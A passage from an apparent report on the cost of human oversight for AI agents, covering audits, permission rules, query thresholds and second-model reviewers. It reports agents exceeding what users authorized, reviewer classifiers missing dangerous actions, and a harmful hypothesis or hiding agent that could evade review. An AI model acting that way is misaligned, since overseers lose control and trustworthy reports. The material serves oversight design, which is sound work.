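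The work may have changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In that time, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If an agent queried a human on 6% of decisions when fixing code and 2% otherwise, this shift alone would cut its overall query rate from 3.3% to 2.8%.

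The users may also have changed. In the same sessions, a message from a novice typically led to about five actions by the agent, and a message from an expert led to about twelve. So as users become more expert, human messages per action can fall by more than half even if the agent stays the same. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, for a total of about 41%.

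### Auditing the decisions nobody asked about

A random audit can help separate these explanations. Each month, a computer picks a random sample of the decisions the agent made alone. An auditor then decides each case without seeing what the agent did, and the designers count how often the agent was wrong. The auditor should be someone other than the mentor and should also recheck some of the mentor's answers, since careless ones could otherwise go unnoticed.

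| Cause of the fall in queries | Errors in decisions made alone | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned | stay low or fall | it also asks less about a fixed set of old cases |
| The agent is overconfident | stay high or rise | it was highly confident in the wrong decisions |
| Someone raised the threshold | rise from the day of the change | the new errors are in cases the agent used to ask about |
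| The mentor approves everything | rise | the auditor also disagrees with the mentor's approvals |
| The work has become easier | stay low | it asks as often as before about a fixed set of old cases |

Detecting a smaller error rate requires a larger sample. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that n random decisions contain no errors is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So an audit of 299 decisions has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and it takes about 10 hours at two minutes per decision.

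| Error rate | Decisions needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

An audit of 299 decisions with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But finding one error doesn't show that the rate is as high as 1%, because an agent with a 0.5% error rate would make at least one error in 78% of such audits. To tell a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate, the auditor needs about 2,400 decisions, which take about 80 hours to check. That sample size allows a 5% chance of wrongly reporting the higher rate and a 10% chance of missing it. Auditing 299 decisions every month takes about 120 hours a year, or 7% of one person's time.

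A 1% error rate means about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, which is tolerable only if the mistakes are minor. Random audits rarely catch the decisions that matter most. In the earlier false-alarm example, the detector missed five dangerous decisions among the roughly 980,000 that the agent made alone. A random audit of 299 of those decisions would have about a 0.15% chance of including any of the five.

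Auditing irreversible decisions separately can therefore help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appear to be irreversible. At the same share, the agent in the running example would make 8,000 irreversible decisions a year, which a person could review in 267 hours. Reviewing them afterwards wouldn't undo any damage, but it would give a much better estimate of how often the agent makes serious mistakes. Auditors should also note whether each mistake affected the result, since Lin and colleagues argue that the need for a person to step in depends on this as well as on how likely the run is to fail.

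Plaut and colleagues' agent has something like a built-in audit. In familiar situations, it chooses its action before it sees the answer to a random query, so comparing the action with the answer gives a fair estimate of its error rate. With the one-measurement settings described above, it makes about 32,000 random queries a year, over 100 times the number needed for a single audit for a 1% error rate.

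### Robots that learn from corrections

Robotics researchers often train robots in rounds. A person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot trains on the corrections before the next round. *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move around while handling objects, reports that takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4% between the first and fourth rounds, averaged over eight tasks. The time people spent in control fell by 72%.

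If the rounds were equally long, a slope of 0.6 on the logarithmic chart would give almost exactly this fall in takeovers. If the slope stayed the same, the robots would need 27% as many takeovers in the eighth round as in the first, compared with 37% in the fourth. But two points don't establish a curve, and the decline could stop sooner because the remaining corrections were concentrated on difficulties specific to each task.

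A steeper decline doesn't always mean that a system needs less help. Over three rounds of tests, *ARMADA* (2025) found that people's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with its own system and 8.8 points with a rival, Sirius. But ARMADA's rate had further to fall. It started higher because a feature that rewinds the robot's movements required more human help.

*Mulligan* (2026) gives clearer evidence that human involvement is a poor measure of a robot's skill. It compares two ways of collecting training data for robots. People controlled the robots for a similar, generally falling share of the video frames with both methods, but the robots' success rates differed in separate tests. An operator also supervised every attempt, so the fall in takeovers didn't free anyone to do other work.

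The number of takeovers also depends on the person. *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An operator who learns to wait through a short stall will take over less often, even if the robot hasn't improved.

Some robots decide when to ask. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot learns a score that predicts when a person would step in. Training lowers the score for actions that people took in recorded demonstrations, so the robot asks less as its behaviour comes to match theirs. A decline in queries is therefore weak evidence about situations that the recordings don't cover.

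### Coding agents in everyday use

Data from coding agents cover far more use than the robot studies, but they combine the effects of better models, more experienced users and changes to the products. Anthropic followed people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

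Permission requests would therefore fall as users gained experience, but mainly because users had turned them off. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, and the rise in interruptions supports this. It acknowledges that these users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

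Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. In 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If a company gives its agents harder work as they improve, the query rate may not fall at all.

Some questions would remain even if the agent understood its user perfectly. Claude Code made 35% of its stops to offer a choice between approaches, and the agent might learn to predict some of these choices. But it made 12% to request missing credentials or access, which it can't get by learning the user's preferences. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

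The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The better results make the fall in interventions much more convincing, though Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. It reports that in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes tasks that failed or had an uncertain outcome, and it doesn't show how often people intervened in each task. Success rates generally rose between January and July, so the agents were improving even though people still had to steer them.

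The amount of agent work was growing at the same time. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked. Interventions per hour of agent work would have had to fall by about two-thirds in that time to keep the number per person the same. If a company adds agents this fast, its mentors may get busier every month even while each agent's query rate falls.

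## Cutting the number of queries, and what each cut costs

A company that forecasts more queries than its oversight budget covers can hire more mentors, run fewer agents or make each agent ask less. Asking less usually makes an agent somewhat less safe or leaves some of its work to people.

### Asking in one block before launch

Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a block of consecutive queries, during which the agent decides nothing alone. Its posterior at the end of the block then serves as the prior in their theorems. This is meant to raise w, the weight of the true hypothesis, before the agent begins to act.

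The argument is informal. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half predict another, the mentor's answer nearly doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. Ten such answers raise a weight of one in a million to about one in a thousand, and twenty raise it to about a half. Each doubling divides the limit in Theorem 1 by 16 if the designers keep α at the same fraction of w.

They also describe a case in which the block achieves almost nothing. As in Christiano's worst case, the wrong hypotheses disagree with the truth one at a time, so each answer removes only one of them. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the mentor could use her whole year's 54,000 queries on the block and raise the weight of the truth only from one in 1,000,000 to one in 946,000. A block also can't rule out a hypothesis whose first false prediction comes after the block ends.

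A block can increase the total, because the agent asks whether or not its hypotheses agree. In the travel agency experiment, one client calls on a quarter of the steps and the other two on a sixteenth each. By the earlier estimate, the agent needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 in all. If the mentor handles every request until the two rarer clients have each called about 140 times, she also handles about 560 from the busiest client, which brings the total to about 840.

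In return, the company can plan the mentor's workload. She answers the block during normal hours, and the launch brings a smaller burst of questions. But the agent has to work at her pace. At 240 answers a day, a block of 10,000 takes her 42 working days, while the agent at full speed makes 10,000 decisions in under four. Designers with stored cases can shorten the block by choosing which cases to use, for example by including equal numbers from each client.

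### Considering fewer hypotheses

A higher α makes the imitator ask less often, but it can push the truth out of the top set. Theorem 2 limits the chance of this to α/w, and a short argument shows why:

1. As Cohen notes in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the expected value of 1 divided by the weight of the truth never rises as answers come in. It starts at 1/w.
2. A positive quantity with this property has at most a one-in-h chance of ever reaching h times its starting value.
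3. The truth can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, so that 1 divided by its weight exceeds 1/α. That is w/α times the starting value, so the chance is at most α/w.

The travel agency's 531,441 equally likely hypotheses give w = 1/531,441. The rough calculation that predicted about 420 queries for that experiment also works for other values of α:

| α | Chance of losing the truth, at most | Estimated queries |
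|---|---|---|
| 10^−14 | 5 in a billion | 420 |
| 10^−8 | 0.5% | 240 |
| 10^−6 | 53% | 180 |

Raising α from 10^−14 to 10^−8 would save more than 40% of the mentor's work, and many designers would accept a risk of 0.5% for that. Raising it again to 10^−6 would save only another 60 queries and leave almost no guarantee.

The designers know w in this toy problem, but in a real one they have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so, and recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. If the designers believe w is one in a million and set α to one in a billion, they expect at most a 0.1% chance of losing the truth, but the theorem guarantees nothing if w is really one in a billion.

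Raising α mid-run can be reasonable if the answers so far have given the truth a much higher weight. It is dangerous if the operators do it because the mentors are exhausted. Queries keep coming when plausible hypotheses still disagree, so the truth may have gained little weight. Cohen pointed out that a harmful hypothesis could delay its harmful predictions in case the operators "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". It can also track the number of queries, because everything it observes about the mentor comes from a query.

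Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking service OpenTable can already change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate when staff are short. This is probably harmless when a mistake only loses a reservation. For irreversible decisions, whoever approves a higher α should have to justify it with evidence about the weight of the truth, not with the length of the queue.

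### Narrowing the task

A narrower task leaves fewer hypotheses and needs fewer measurements to describe each situation. Under the local-generalization formula with a 1% extra risk, using one measurement instead of two cuts the estimate from about 430,000 queries to about 20,000.

However, somebody may still have to do the work the agent gives up. Suppose 5% of the running example's decisions concern leases, and the agent asks about half of those. Taking leases away from the agent removes 25,000 queries, but if people then decide all 50,000 lease cases themselves, they make 25,000 more decisions than before. Narrowing reduces the human workload only if the company can drop the excluded work or give it to a simpler system.

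Designers can also train an agent to choose actions that need no approval. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to propose fewer unnecessary actions that require high authority. The archive agent could similarly move doubtful files to cheap storage instead of asking whether to delete them. The company would pay for storage but could still use or delete the files later.

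### Approving rules and plans

A mentor can answer many questions at once by approving a rule. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users of the company's coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

The broadest rule of this kind is a sandbox, a closed area in which the agent may act freely. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands there without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The sandbox therefore removed 93% of the questions Codex would have asked if it had asked about every action. The same reduction in the running example would leave 72,000 queries a year, still a third more than the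 mentor can answer.

The drawback of a rule is that it also covers cases the mentor never considered. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files, and the agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one project the command deletes only files that the agent can recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and its history, because each project defines "clean" differently. A rule that approves the command by name allows both deletions.

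Tired users tend to write rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that pre-approves shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules that in practice do the same, such as allowing anything that runs in Python. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff with similar rules. Claude Code's automatic mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but ignores those that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

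Software can also derive narrow rules from the task itself. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, which turns a task description into a list of exactly the operations the task needs and blocks everything else. For 71 of 100 test tasks, the original description was clear enough to produce the same permissions as a fully specified version. If each of the other 29 needed one clarifying question, a person would answer 29 questions for 100 tasks, however many operations the tasks involved. Mistakes in the rules nearly always block legitimate operations, so they reduce usefulness more than safety.

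Approving a plan works in a similar way, and Anthropic's rejection rates suggest that people read plans more carefully than single requests. No published study appears to have counted how many queries plan approval saves, but a plan that takes ten minutes to review saves time only if it replaces more than five two-minute queries. If the running example's agent groups its million decisions into plans of 50, reviewing all 20,000 plans takes 3,333 hours, nearly twice the time the mentor has. Reviewing only the riskier plans could reduce that. A plan also can't settle questions that first come up during the work, which is when most of the gaps in the HiL-Bench tasks became visible.

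### Letting another model answer first

The largest measured reductions come from putting a second model between the agent and the person. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate Codex agent judges each request to act outside the sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, this reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. The working agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, the running example's mentor would receive 300 queries a year, which would take ten hours a year to answer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in Claude Code's automatic mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

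The error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions allowed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review, invented cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's automatic mode, 52 real cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's automatic mode, deliberately vague requests | 81% | 20% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, and varied how clearly each request named its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 253 actions that followed, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and the system allowed 115 of these. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier, which doesn't check edits to files inside the project, for example. Among the actions it did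 check, the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous ones.

Vague requests are a hard test for this classifier because it is known to be weak at judging whether the user consented. A language model also labelled the actions, with some human checking. Still, 17% looks optimistic for a company whose staff give vague instructions, as people often do. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

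Inattentive people may do worse than any of these reviewers. Anthropic studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the sessions in automatic mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

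A reviewer can do better if it sees what an action does. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, works like this:

1. It saves a copy of the sandbox and runs the proposed command there, without a network connection.
2. It gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects, such as deleted files, attempts to connect to the internet and passwords that the command read.
3. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the copy and gives the agent the reason.

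In 682 tasks where the obvious way to carry out a request causes harm, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Checking real effects therefore reduced harm without adding many false alarms, but it works only for actions that a computer can undo, which excludes payments and emails to clients.

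### Errors that both models share

The second model helps only when it catches an error the agent has made. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions a year without recognizing the danger, and the second model misses 10% of dangerous actions in tests. If the two models make their errors independently, the second model will miss about ten of the 100. If it repeats half of the agent's errors, it will miss 50.

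Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often this happens when models grade essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. They compared a cheap classifier called Jev with three language models. On the cases that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. When Jev decided the cases it was confident about and a language model decided the rest, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. This arrangement saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

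Grading is partly a matter of taste, and all the models may have been stricter than the human graders. Models might share fewer errors about whether a command deletes a database. But a company should measure how often two models make the same error before it multiplies their error rates.

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

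Choosing stronger models doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to review their own agents. A reviewer should share fewer errors with the agent if it comes from another company or has different information. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a request. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find mistakes the judges share. For a deferring agent, the mentor could supply those answers. Checking 1% of the 72,000 requests the second model handles would take her 24 hours a year.

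A reviewing model also changes what the theorems guarantee. Cohen and colleagues compare their imitator with whoever answers its queries. If a model answers nearly all of them, the agent learns to act as that model would, and the guarantee covers only events that would be unlikely with the model in charge. It doesn't protect against a disastrous action that the model would approve and the human would refuse. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review when an agent hides its intentions, because it can make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

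Peak load also remains a problem. A company that expects 300 queries a year will probably have nobody on duty to answer them. If something unfamiliar makes the reviewer reject actions it normally approves, all 300 could arrive in an hour.

### Comparing the measures

The table includes four measures from earlier sections: allowing a few mistakes, Kosoy's rule, better signals of uncertainty and grouped queries. Several of the measures can work together. For example, a block of queries that raises the weight of the truth also makes a higher α safer.

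| Measure | Total queries | Peak load | Waiting time | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of queries before launch | Similar or higher | Lower at launch | The agent works at the mentor's pace during the block | Wrong hypotheses disagree with the truth early |
| Higher α | Lower | Lower | Shorter queue | α is still far below the weight of the truth |
| Narrower task | Lower, but people may inherit the work | Lower if that work can wait | Shorter queue | The agent recognizes what is outside its task |
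| Approved rules and plans | Much lower for routine work | Lower, unless many new plans arrive together | None for cases they cover | The approval suits cases the mentor didn't foresee |
| Another model answers first | Much lower | Lower on ordinary days, perhaps not after a sudden change | Short for most requests, unchanged for the rest | The two models seldom share dangerous errors |
| A few mistakes allowed | Much lower in the worst case | Lower | Shorter queue | No single mistake is catastrophic |
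| Kosoy's rule | Low if ε/δ is small | Depends on when harmful hypotheses err | Shorter queue | Harmless hypotheses make only tolerable mistakes |
| Better uncertainty signals | Lower, through fewer false alarms | Little change when all agents meet the same new situation | Shorter queue | The signals still work on unfamiliar cases |
| Grouped queries | Higher | Higher during a session | Longer if questions wait for a session | The mentor loses more time to interruptions than to extra questions |
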